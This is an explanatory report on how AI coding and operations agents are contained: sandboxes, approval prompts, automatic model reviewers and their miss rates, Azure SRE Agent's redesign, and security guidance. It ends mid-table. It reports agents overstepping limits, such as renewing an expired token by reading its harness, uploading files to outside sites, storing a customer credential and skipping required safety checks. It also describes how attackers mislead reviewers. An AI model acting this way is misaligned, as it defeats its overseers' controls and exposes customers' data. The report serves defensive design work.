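Researchers have tested most limits outside the model against fixed sets of attacks, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Defenses inside the model once looked nearly perfect on such tests, then failed when attackers adapted to them. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tailors attacks to each defense, achieved a meaningful success rate against most of the defenses that had stopped a fixed attack. An attacker may also get around an enforced limit, as the deletion on another disk volume shows.

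A perfect score can also be weak evidence that a safeguard works. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) calls the perfect results of its own enforced check "a correctness result, not a robustness estimate", because the check follows fixed rules and was almost certain to score perfectly. In an earlier test by Hossain and Mahmud, none of six hostile web pages caused harm, but the models never attempted a harmful action, so the gate had nothing to block. Hossain and Mahmud recommend reporting both how many harmful actions a model attempts and how many succeed.

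Real workloads may also differ from the tests. Jing used one Windows computer and 54 ordinary tasks, and Lee and Lee used a single lookup tool. The same limits could block far more or far less of the work that a company's agents do. *AgentDyn* (2026), which presents a benchmark designed to be more realistic, still warns that the benchmark cannot capture the full variety of real environments.

A benchmark also cannot detect harm that its designers overlooked, including harm from a series of permitted actions, because they decide in advance which actions count as violations. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) states a similar limit on its mathematical guarantee, which does not cover an unsafe action that the written policy permits.

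## Coding assistants: sandboxes, approval prompts and automatic approval

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can work on a programmer's own computer, where they read and edit files and run shell commands. Selling these agents lets both companies observe permission systems in daily use as well as in tests. A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses the commands can reach, and an approval system determines which actions need the user's consent first. Users consent to nearly everything, so both companies now offer a second model that can answer in the user's place. This is likelihood-based permission in widely used products, and the companies have published error rates for it.

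### What a command can reach

Codex's sandbox is on by default, and the operating system enforces it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A command can change files only in the workspace (the project's folder and some temporary folders) and cannot use the network. Some folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including those that hold the project's version history and Codex's settings. A sandboxed command therefore can't edit those settings the way the agents in Hossain and Mahmud's tests edited theirs.

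Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but users have to turn it on. Commands can then write only to the working folder and a temporary folder, and connect only to approved addresses. They can still read almost the whole computer unless the user blocks more of it. Anthropic explains that the file and network limits depend on each other. An agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, and an agent able to change any file could alter the system to gain network access.

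Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's built-in file-editing tools or its control of the screen, which rely on approval instead. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. An administrator can make it refuse to run them, which is closer to the default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

### When the agent must ask

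Codex asks for approval before editing a file outside the workspace or running a command that needs the network. Claude Code has several modes. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, it edits files in the project without asking, and a second model reviews most other actions that could change something.

The sandbox and the approval prompt catch different problems. Suppose a user approves a command that runs a project's tests. The tests may load a package that contains hostile code, which no one can see from the prompt, but the sandbox can still keep that code from contacting an unapproved address. But if the user has allowed connections to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the sandbox won't stop a command that publishes the company's private code there. To stop it, a person or another program has to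 examine the action itself.

At PocketOS, either sandbox's default rules would probably have let the agent read the token it found. Both would then have blocked the deletion until somebody approved a connection to Railway. But Crane hosted his whole service there and might already have approved the address for ordinary work.

These are the latest documented defaults for interactive use:

| Default | Claude Code | Codex |
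|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Working folder and a temporary folder | Workspace, including temporary folders |
| Network access from the sandbox | None without approval | None without approval |
| Who answers approval requests | A second model | The user |

*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), an independent article, reports that Codex kept its default sandbox and approval policy when OpenAI retired an older approval setting in August. Users can switch to automatic approval, which OpenAI calls Auto-review, but in the desktop app they must enable it first. OpenAI advises starting most tasks with ordinary approval requests.

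Anthropic first released auto mode as an optional research preview. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) then announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. When a developer runs Claude Code from a script, with no user present, it starts in Manual mode and refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for that approval in advance.

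### How people answer the prompts

Sandboxes reduce the number of approval prompts. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut them by 84% in Anthropic's own use of Claude Code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted somebody.

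Users approve almost all the requests they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and Anthropic's August announcement put it at 97%. These figures alone don't prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves an even larger share, 99.1%.

Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. In each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed six that testers had refused.

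The testers were not protecting their own projects, so a company's engineers might do better with their own database at stake. But the share of dangerous commands the testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An engineer who works with an agent all day can easily see that many prompts.

Many users also disable some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which in practice allows nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules inside OpenAI, including one that always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself without a sandbox or prompts.

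### A survey of 203 developers

Programmers usually review the code an agent writes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about reviewing both the code and the agent's actions. They recruited in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a website that pays study participants. From 583 submissions, they removed those that were incomplete, duplicate, suspiciously fast or apparently machine-written.

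Reviewing the generated code is a separate check from reviewing the assistant's actions, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Of the other 97, 65 (67%) did so, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

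The 61% is less alarming than it looks because it includes everyone who often approved even one of the survey's seven kinds of action without close review. For each kind, the share of all respondents who did so ranged from 21%, for reading secrets and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues accept that a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar or carries little risk. That is a good defense of approving a web search at a glance, but not of approving access to a file of passwords that quickly.

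Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many prompts they face. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to have other safeguards.

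Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve actions without close attention in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Prompts might therefore work better if they showed what an action would change, though Wu and colleagues present this as an idea to test.

All these answers are self-reported and cover habits over the past month. The respondents, almost two thirds of whom lived in the United States, do not represent developers in general. The survey also had no question about which actions respondents had approved in advance through their settings, so it may miss some unreviewed actions.

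### How often automatic approval is wrong

Having a second model review actions avoids the fatigue people develop from repeated approval prompts, but the model can wrongly block a harmless action or allow a dangerous one. Anthropic measured both errors before auto mode became the default. The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees. It wrongly allowed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to places it should not go, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

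The last group had only 52 cases, so its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It is still the most relevant of the three because its cases were mistakes Claude had actually made. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In Li and Zhao's terms, it identified the authority the action used but misjudged the authority the user had granted. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

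The system first makes a quick, cautious judgment, then examines more carefully whatever that judgment would block. Anthropic could have made the reviewer stricter by using the quick judgment alone, which wrongly allowed only 6.6% of the 52 cases. But it also blocked 850 in every 10,000 harmless actions, compared with 40 for the complete system. The agent can usually just try a different route after a refusal, but after three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

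Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which Codex was overeager, so it allowed nearly one in ten. In their illustrative sample, Auto-review refused seven of 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720, which is a large gain for anyone who wants to leave an agent working overnight.

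### The case for relying on measured risk

One argument for automatic approval is that limits don't protect users who turn them off. Codex's default limits block many ordinary actions, such as downloading a page, until the user approves them. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this friction drives people to Full Access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

Suppose users leave a safeguard on for a share *k* of their work, and it stops a share *c* of dangerous actions while it is on. If the danger is spread evenly over the work, the safeguard stops *k* × *c* of those actions overall. A strict system that stops 99% but is on for half the work stops 49.5%. A reviewer that stops 89% and is on for 90% of the work stops about 80%. The strict system does better only if users keep it on for more than 81% of their work. (The shares of work and the 99% are invented.)

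An automatic reviewer makes mistakes, but the person it replaces has often stopped reading the approval prompts. The reviewer did much better than manual approval in Anthropic's experiment, and some evidence from real use also favors it. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026 and used a model to grade the harm in each. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people choose their own mode, and some may choose manual approval for their most dangerous work.

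Automatic review can also make judgments that a fixed rule cannot. A fixed rule on deleting branches (separate lines of work on the code) would either block deletions the user wanted or allow mistaken ones. A model that reads the user's request can try to tell them apart, and a 17% failure rate on the difficult cases may be tolerable if the user can restore the branch.

Finally, a builder can extend an agent's authority as evidence accumulates, much as employers extend a new engineer's access. Anthropic moved auto mode from a preview to the default in stages and published test results as it did so. Trębacz and colleagues write that growing use inside OpenAI gave them more confidence in offering Auto-review widely, and they hope that people will eventually be able to trust agents with the same permissions as employees. A company that refused to extend its agents' authority would lose a lot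 of useful work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more sets of code changes, although adopters may have been more productive to begin with.

### The worst-case reply

A good track record is still weak evidence of how a system handles inputs that an attacker chooses, even if the record includes tests with attackers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into logs of real coding sessions and found that auto mode missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the system, the miss rate fell to 7%, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. That is a real improvement, but an attacker who knows about it can keep looking for attacks that auto mode still misses.

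In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded. This result deserves less weight than the number of attempts suggests, because they were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios that the testers had prepared against an older model. Even though all 72 failed, as many as 4% of similar scenarios could still work. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of the attacks on the newer models succeeded, so the test could hardly show what auto mode added.

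Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that human and automated testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. An attack that works on Auto-review may work against every customer who uses it, whereas inattentive human reviewers, though worse on average, do not all make the same mistake at once.

Rare errors also add up when agents take many actions. Auto-review refused seven of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's illustrative sample. If all seven were dangerous and the reviewer caught 90.3% of dangerous actions, as it did in testing, it missed about 0.75 per 10,000 actions. At that rate, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would have about 75 misses a day. Some of the seven were probably false alarms, so the real number may be much lower. Many misses would do little damage, but a single one that reaches a production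 database could do serious harm.

The record may not apply to the next model either. The reviewer in auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described it, and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. A company may replace both its agent and the reviewer within months, whereas an employee with a good record is still the same person a year later.

Anthropic accepts part of this reply. It still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when the actions make high-stakes changes to production systems, and it says auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who already reviews each action carefully. In another engineering post, Anthropic writes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate" and that it has put most of its engineering effort into containment, meaning limits on what an agent can reach. It adds that many of its most surprising security failures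 have also been in containment.

Users can't switch off a limit that their employer controls, which weakens the argument from friction. OpenAI requires Codex to stay in the sandbox when its employees use it. The company's network policy allows expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Auto-review then handles routine requests within those rules. In the formula above, *k* is 1 for the sandbox, and the reviewer has fewer chances to make a disastrous mistake.

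Combining a sandbox with a model reviewer is less secure if the reviewer can change what the sandbox allows. In auto mode, Claude lists the network addresses that a sandboxed command needs, and the reviewer approves or refuses them along with the command. The operating system reliably enforces these limits, but a model decides which addresses to allow. Auto mode also has "hard denies", which are kinds of action that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. The reviewer could still approve such an action if it fails to recognize it as one of these kinds.

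According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user tells Claude not to publish any code, the reviewer treats this as a reason to block publishing. But the reviewer rereads the conversation for each decision, so it can miss the instruction if Claude Code has shortened the conversation and dropped that message. Users who need a guarantee are better off with a deny rule, which applies in every mode. Lemkin could have used one for his code freeze at Replit. A deny rule may still fail to match if the agent words a command differently, as with Jing's disguised commands.

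The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it prepares the agent's environment, then removes them before the agent starts. This protects the secrets without requiring Codex to recognize any commands, and the agent cannot use them however an attacker words the request. The agent also cannot do any job that requires a secret, such as testing new code against a live payment service, so somebody has to run the test or give the agent a credential with narrower authority.

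## Azure SRE Agent: running an agent that is expected to go wrong

The cloud version of Codex protects secrets by removing them before the agent starts, but an agent that repairs live systems needs credentials while it works. Microsoft sells one such agent, Azure SRE Agent, named for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. It investigates failures in systems hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and can restart or reconfigure them. Microsoft has deployed more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and credits them with mitigating over 35,000 incidents.

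In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026), two Azure SRE Agent engineers explain how they redesigned the agent. They assume that "the agent will eventually do the wrong thing", with or without an attacker. The agent already had narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval for changes. The engineers kept all three, but a year in production convinced them these were not enough.

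### Four failures without an attacker

In an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired while it was preparing a code change. The agent read the source code of its harness, the software that runs it and fetches its credentials, and worked out the login procedure. It then asked a researcher to complete a login and saved the new tokens for reuse, so the expiry limited the agent only until it got new tokens.

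On another occasion, the agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for it, so it uploaded the file to a free text-recognition website. The file was only a test image, but a customer's data could have leaked the same way. Narrow permissions on Azure resources could not have prevented the upload, because the website was open to anyone.

The agent also found a customer's credential in a code repository. It repeated the credential in its report and saved it to its long-term memory, along with a reminder that the credential was off limits.

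In the fourth failure, the agent was instructed to complete five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine, which means shutting it down and releasing its hardware. The logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. The job required permission to deallocate machines, so a scope narrow enough to prevent the mistake would also have prevented the job. A person could have stopped the deallocation if asked to approve it, but the agent used a route that the approval policy didn't cover.

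If every action required approval, a person would have to run the system one click at a time, and people tire of approval prompts. Mehta and Agarwal want to require approval only for irreversible actions with serious consequences, and to make many more of the other actions safe to run without it.

They also write that if the environment permits something, the agent will eventually do it. This claim works better as a worst-case assumption than as a forecast. An agent that takes a million steps a year, with a one-in-a-billion chance of some mistake at each step, would make that mistake about once every thousand years on average. But nobody can reliably measure chances that small, so a designer can't safely rule the mistake out.

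### Using credentials without holding them

The original design put the harness, tools, credentials and model-written code on one machine. A check running there could inspect the agent's commands, but the agent could also read, change or stop the check. Mehta and Agarwal moved the tools and the model's code into a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. The agent can install packages and run any program inside it. The policies and credential system are outside it, as is a boundary that blocks outgoing connections by default.

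Isolation can fail, as it did for OpenAI in July, so it also matters what an intruder would find inside the microVM. Tools such as git still request credentials in the usual way, but they now receive a handle, a string that is useless by itself. A proxy outside the microVM replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential only if the request meets four conditions:

- It belongs to the tool call that is currently running.
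- It is going to the authorized destination, such as one particular repository.
- It performs the approved operation, such as pushing one branch.
- Nobody has used the handle before.

An attacker who steals a handle therefore gets nothing useful. A list of approved websites would not have been enough, because the agent needs GitHub for its work, and a planted instruction could make it post a real credential on a public GitHub page.

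The handle does not control what the agent pushes, so bad code can still reach the right branch. An attacker could also plant an instruction that includes their own GitHub token and tells the agent to push customer data to their repository. To stop this, the proxy would have to check the exact destination of every request, including those without a handle. Mehta and Agarwal do not discuss this case.

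Secrets can also reach the agent in ordinary data, like the password it memorized. In August, Microsoft was running an internal pilot of a filter that removes sensitive values from tool results before those results reach the model. The filter can remove only the secrets it detects.

### Which actions need a person, and whose authority counts

At the time of the August article, the agent could read without approval, needed a person's approval to change anything, and could not delete. Mehta and Agarwal consider this safe but crude, because restarting a spare test machine requires the same approval as restarting a critical one. They are building a separate guard that scores the risk of each action based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it, so that low-risk actions can run without approval.

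This is likelihood-based permission again, much like Claude Code's auto mode, which they cite. It conflicts somewhat with their preference for fixed rules over a model's judgment, and they admit that this is the least settled part of the design. A fixed rule could have covered their example by preventing the agent from deallocating a machine unless all five checks had returned a result.

Human approval also depends on what the person values at the time. In a demonstration Microsoft published, the agent offered three ways to restore a database connection. The person approved the fastest, which enabled public network access to the server, although the agent had recommended it for non-production systems. That was reasonable in a demonstration, but an engineer would also be tempted by the fastest repair during an outage.

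A team shares one agent, which creates another problem. A junior employee could ask it to do something that only an administrator may do, or teach it something that later influences an administrator's session. Security engineers call a program that someone can use this way a confused deputy. The redesign sets the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to the caller's role before the model starts reasoning. If *U* is the caller's authority and *E* is what the environment allows, then every action *a* should satisfy

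auth(*a*) ⊆ *U* ∩ *E*

The environment can narrow the caller's authority, but the agent can never widen it.

### The agent and its environment

The article's contents don't fully support the contrast in its title. Blocking a network address or refusing to fill in a credential limits the actions the agent's output can cause, so restricting the environment also restricts the agent. Narrow scopes and short-lived tokens, which the title seems to dismiss, were already limits outside the model.

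The disagreement is over where to put a limit and whether the agent can influence it. The expired token was a limit, but the agent had access to the means of replacing it. Mehta and Agarwal now ask whether an agent can inspect, change or bypass the software that controls it, which is close to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. Bhattarai and Vu's Trinity lists every command in advance. Mehta and Agarwal's design instead lets the agent run anything inside the microVM and limits the effects outside, which suits investigations that nobody can plan.

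Microsoft is also trying to change how its own models behave. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, would require a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules the way the agent did when its token expired. The draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

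### Approval settings in the product

The product's documented settings are looser than the August article suggests. New agents start in Review mode, which asks for approval before changing Azure resources. But Microsoft's *Run Modes* lists Autonomous mode as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks, which can start without anyone in the conversation. In 2025, Microsoft promised that by default the agent would never change Azure resources without explicit human approval. Review mode does not require approval for emails, Teams messages or queries to outside data sources.

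Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, but advises customers to watch the agent for two to four weeks and then switch to Autonomous mode for the kinds of action they always approve. If a customer sees 50 proposals in that time and all are good, the true rate of bad ones could still be as high as about 6%.

The agent's permissions still apply in Autonomous mode. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, if a customer gives the agent Reader access, it must borrow an administrator's credentials to restart a service. In a deep investigation, the agent can reuse the borrowed authority for every operation in the task, which gives it much broader access than a single-use handle would. Even Reader access comes with a role that lets the agent close alerts and change monitoring settings across a subscription (a customer's container for Azure resources). An attacker who controlled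 the agent could use that role to hide an intrusion.

Customers can also set rules that allow a tool, deny it or require approval (an "ask" rule). Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* says that Autonomous mode automatically approves anything under an "ask" rule. Any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, which skips approval even in Review mode unless an administrator has denied the tool. Letting any user skip approval this way is hard to reconcile with the statement in *Run Modes* that only administrators can approve actions, or with the principle that a caller's role limits the agent.

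The rules match tool names and, for some tools, command text. A rule against deletions through the shell does not match Python code, which might make the same deletion request if the agent's credentials allow it. Mehta and Agarwal report that they recently closed a similar gap, in which an action blocked in one tool was still possible through another channel.

Administrators can add hooks, which are scripts or model-based checks that run at set points, such as before a tool call. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* warns that its sample list of dangerous commands is "not a security boundary", because a command spelled slightly differently can get past it. If a hook crashes, the action goes ahead unless an administrator changes this setting. A hook can also override a rule that denies a tool.

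### An open network by default

The article and the documentation differ most on the network. The agent has three network modes. Unrestricted allows any internet address, Limited allows only listed ones, and Azure VNet sends much of the traffic through the customer's virtual network, where the customer's firewall can inspect it. In mid-2026, Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* gave Unrestricted as the default and said that it creates "unnecessary risk" in production.

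Unrestricted was still the default in October 2026, according to Microsoft's *Network Controls*, which recommends it only for short-term development or test environments without sensitive data. Microsoft's *Configure Network Controls* says the setting allows all outbound traffic, but its *Security Overview* says code in the sandbox can reach only "known service domains". If Unrestricted does allow all outbound traffic, a new customer's agent could upload a screenshot to a public website, as the test agent did.

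An open default is practical because an investigation may need package registries, code repositories and the customer's own tools, and Microsoft cannot know in advance which ones each customer uses. When the network blocks an important data source, the investigation is incomplete. But customers who never change the setting keep a configuration that Microsoft advises against for production. The "default-deny" boundary in the August article protects only customers who choose it.

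Azure VNet mode also has gaps. Microsoft's *Network Requirements* explains that the mode covers traffic from the sandbox, but the agent's built-in Azure tools and some connectors run elsewhere and use a different route. Some of what the agent sends therefore does not pass through the customer's firewall.

Microsoft has chosen stricter defaults for a narrower job. *azure sre agent*, a collection of Microsoft posts about the product, describes a preview announced in November 2026 for debugging applications on one Azure service. The preview can recommend a repair but cannot change anything, so a person has to carry the repair out. It uses the caller's identity, restricts outgoing traffic and runs in a sandbox that Microsoft deletes when the session ends.

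### Evidence from outside Microsoft

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the product's maker. Mehta and Agarwal are candid about failures, but they report no rates of blocked attacks or wrongly refused work, and no outside test of the redesign. The four incidents are good evidence that the old design had flaws, but much weaker evidence that the redesign fixed them.

Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026) reports that Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at Enclave AI, found a way to watch agents at work, including their exchanges with users, without proper authentication. The flaw was in the gateway that carries the agent's communications and had a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, according to Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

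Microsoft disclosed a second flaw by early August, with a CVSS score of 9.9. Callahan (2026), in *CVSS 9.9 Flaw in Azure SRE Agent Breaks OBO Flow*, reports that customers could not patch it themselves. The service failed to check authorization, so someone who already had some access could gain more. The rule that a caller's authority must never widen is meant to prevent this.

Neither flaw required anyone to trick the model. The design relies on a proxy, an identity service, virtual machines and several layers of rules, which is far more software than the small reference monitor Anderson had in mind. Mehta and Agarwal mention neither flaw in their article, which they published two weeks after Callahan's report.

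## What government and industry guidance tells builders to assume

Mehta and Agarwal's premise, that an agent will eventually do the wrong thing, is now close to official advice. Cybersecurity agencies in five countries, the security nonprofit OWASP and Amazon's cloud business all tell builders to expect failures and limit the damage. Singapore's government gives similar advice but leaves builders more room to judge how likely a failure is.

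The guidance documents differ most on how much authority to give an agent that might fail. For example, a shop may want an agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders, send replies and issue refunds. One customer writes that a £30 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The next email may come from a thief and contain instructions for the agent.

### Planning for an agent that gets fooled

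Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection and recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that nobody can fully fix a language model. Builders should therefore reduce the chance and impact of an attack, and some systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model.

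David C fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. Builders of agents have no equivalent fix to adopt, so a better default would have to limit what the agent can do.

The broadest official statement is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with two American agencies, including CISA, and the national cybersecurity centers of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. The six agencies tell organizations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of their scenarios, someone asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs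 because its permissions allow it, even though that person has no authority over them.

The agencies also recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when. This bases permissions on how likely the agent is to cause harm, which fits poorly with their warning that gaps in current evaluations make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". A cautious organization could address both by expanding access after good results, but only to actions whose worst outcome it could tolerate even if the evaluations were wrong.

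OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines its subject as a weakness that lets a model's faulty output cause damage, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". OWASP names three root causes, which in the shop might look like this:

- Excessive functionality: the refund tool can also change a customer's delivery address.
- Excessive permissions: the tool's credential can send money to any bank account.
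- Excessive autonomy: the agent can issue a large refund without anyone's approval.

Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of the top risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes the entry in terms of the same three excesses. A vote of practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking, and a collection of real incidents counted for the rest, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Of the 7,714 incidents, 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

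Prompt injection came first in the vote, but the incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low incident count to good defenses. The count could also be low because attacks are rare or because victims fail to notice or report them, so the shop shouldn't treat it as an estimate of its own risk. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to builders: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They should instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

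AWS's *Design principles* for agents tell builders to treat every input as untrusted and every output as potentially harmful, including what an agent reads from its own memory or receives from other agents. They also tell builders to give each agent its own identity and the minimum privileges for its job. This second rule limits the damage when a check under the first one misses something. For example, a filter might not recognize a fraudulent refund, but a credential that can only return money to the original card still keeps the thief from sending the money elsewhere.

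### Whether any of this is binding

None of these documents is binding by itself. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make recommendations, with a disclaimer that the material is general. David C wrote a blog post, and OWASP and AWS have no power to make law. A customer could still write any of this advice into a contract.

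The six agencies also refer readers to two documents from NIST, the US standards institute. One is its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and covers AI in general. The other describes zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request, even one from inside its own network. The agencies' support-ticket scenario shows why such checks matter for agents. An organization grants an agent broad access at startup and does not check that access again. An attacker who compromises one of the agent's components uses its permissions to reach customer accounts, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

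### Whose privileges the agent should have

David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A model that reads a random outsider's email should therefore not have access to privileged tools, because nobody would give the outsider that access.

David C's rule differs from the one in Microsoft's redesign of Azure SRE Agent, which limits the agent to the authority of whoever is asking. If a shop manager tells an agent to clear the inbox, Microsoft's rule lets the agent issue any refund the manager could, as long as the environment allows it. Under David C's rule, the agent loses that authority when it opens a customer's email.

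If the model has read text from several parties, the natural extension is to allow only what all of them may do. Writing *P*₁ to *P_k* for the authority of each party, every action *a* must then satisfy

auth(*a*) ⊆ *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P_k*

A successful injection then gains the attacker nothing, because the agent can do only what the attacker could already do. But if the customer forwards a note from the courier, who has no right to see the order, the agent can no longer look the order up. David C also does not discuss when the agent may regain its privileges. It is probably safest to restore them only in a new session, since the email stays in the model's context until then.

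Whether the agent can issue a refund depends on what customers can do without help from staff. If the shop's website automatically refunds a customer who reports a broken item worth less than £50, the agent may do the same, but if customers can only ask for a refund, the agent can only pass on the request. The shop also needs to know who the customer is. Anyone can write an email that claims to come from somebody else, so if the sender hasn't logged in, the agent may need to be limited to what a stranger could do.

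A shop that wants automatic refunds can still follow the rule by splitting the job, as Jacob and colleagues did with their shopping agent. One model reads the email and returns only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary software then checks the order and refunds the original card. A customer can still lie about the kettle, as they could on a web form.

### How Singapore sets the bounds

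IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) begins with a risk assessment. IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the framework in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It asks an organization to consider two groups of factors before it deploys an agent:

- Impact depends on how much error the business can tolerate, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, how many kinds of action it can take, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo its actions.
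- Likelihood depends on how much the agent decides for itself, how complex the task and the system are, how exposed the agent is to outside systems, and whether an outside company provides or operates it.

The shop's agent does badly on most of the first group because it handles money and personal data and sends messages that nobody can unsend. The shop could make mistakes less likely by having the agent follow a fixed procedure. IMDA sets no weights and no passing score, so each shop has to decide whether the risk that remains after its safeguards is tolerable, and two careful shops could reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

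Because likelihood counts in assessing risk, a builder could use a low estimate to justify an agent that could do a lot of damage. IMDA comes closer to a worst-case assumption in its advice on limiting agents. It recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, and prefers blocking a tool through access controls over forbidding its use in a prompt. It also recommends having a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

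Each agent should have a unique identity that other systems can verify, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If the shop's agent logged in as an employee, no one could tell from the payment records whether the agent or the employee had issued a refund. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. It acknowledges that current identity systems handle agents poorly, because they are usually designed for one individual with fixed permissions, while an agent may serve several people with different rights.

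IMDA's case studies show how companies apply these factors. Dayos, which automates office work, scored each type of IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether the action could be undone and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and does not handle the remaining 10%. The first group includes password resets, which Dayos considers fully reversible. However, if an impostor gets a password reset, an engineer can reset it again but cannot undo what the impostor read while logged in.

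### The same refund under each document

The documents lead to different permissions for the shop's agent. The entries below are interpretations, because none of the documents addresses this exact agent.

| Guidance | May the agent read customer email? | May it refund £30? | What the shop must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
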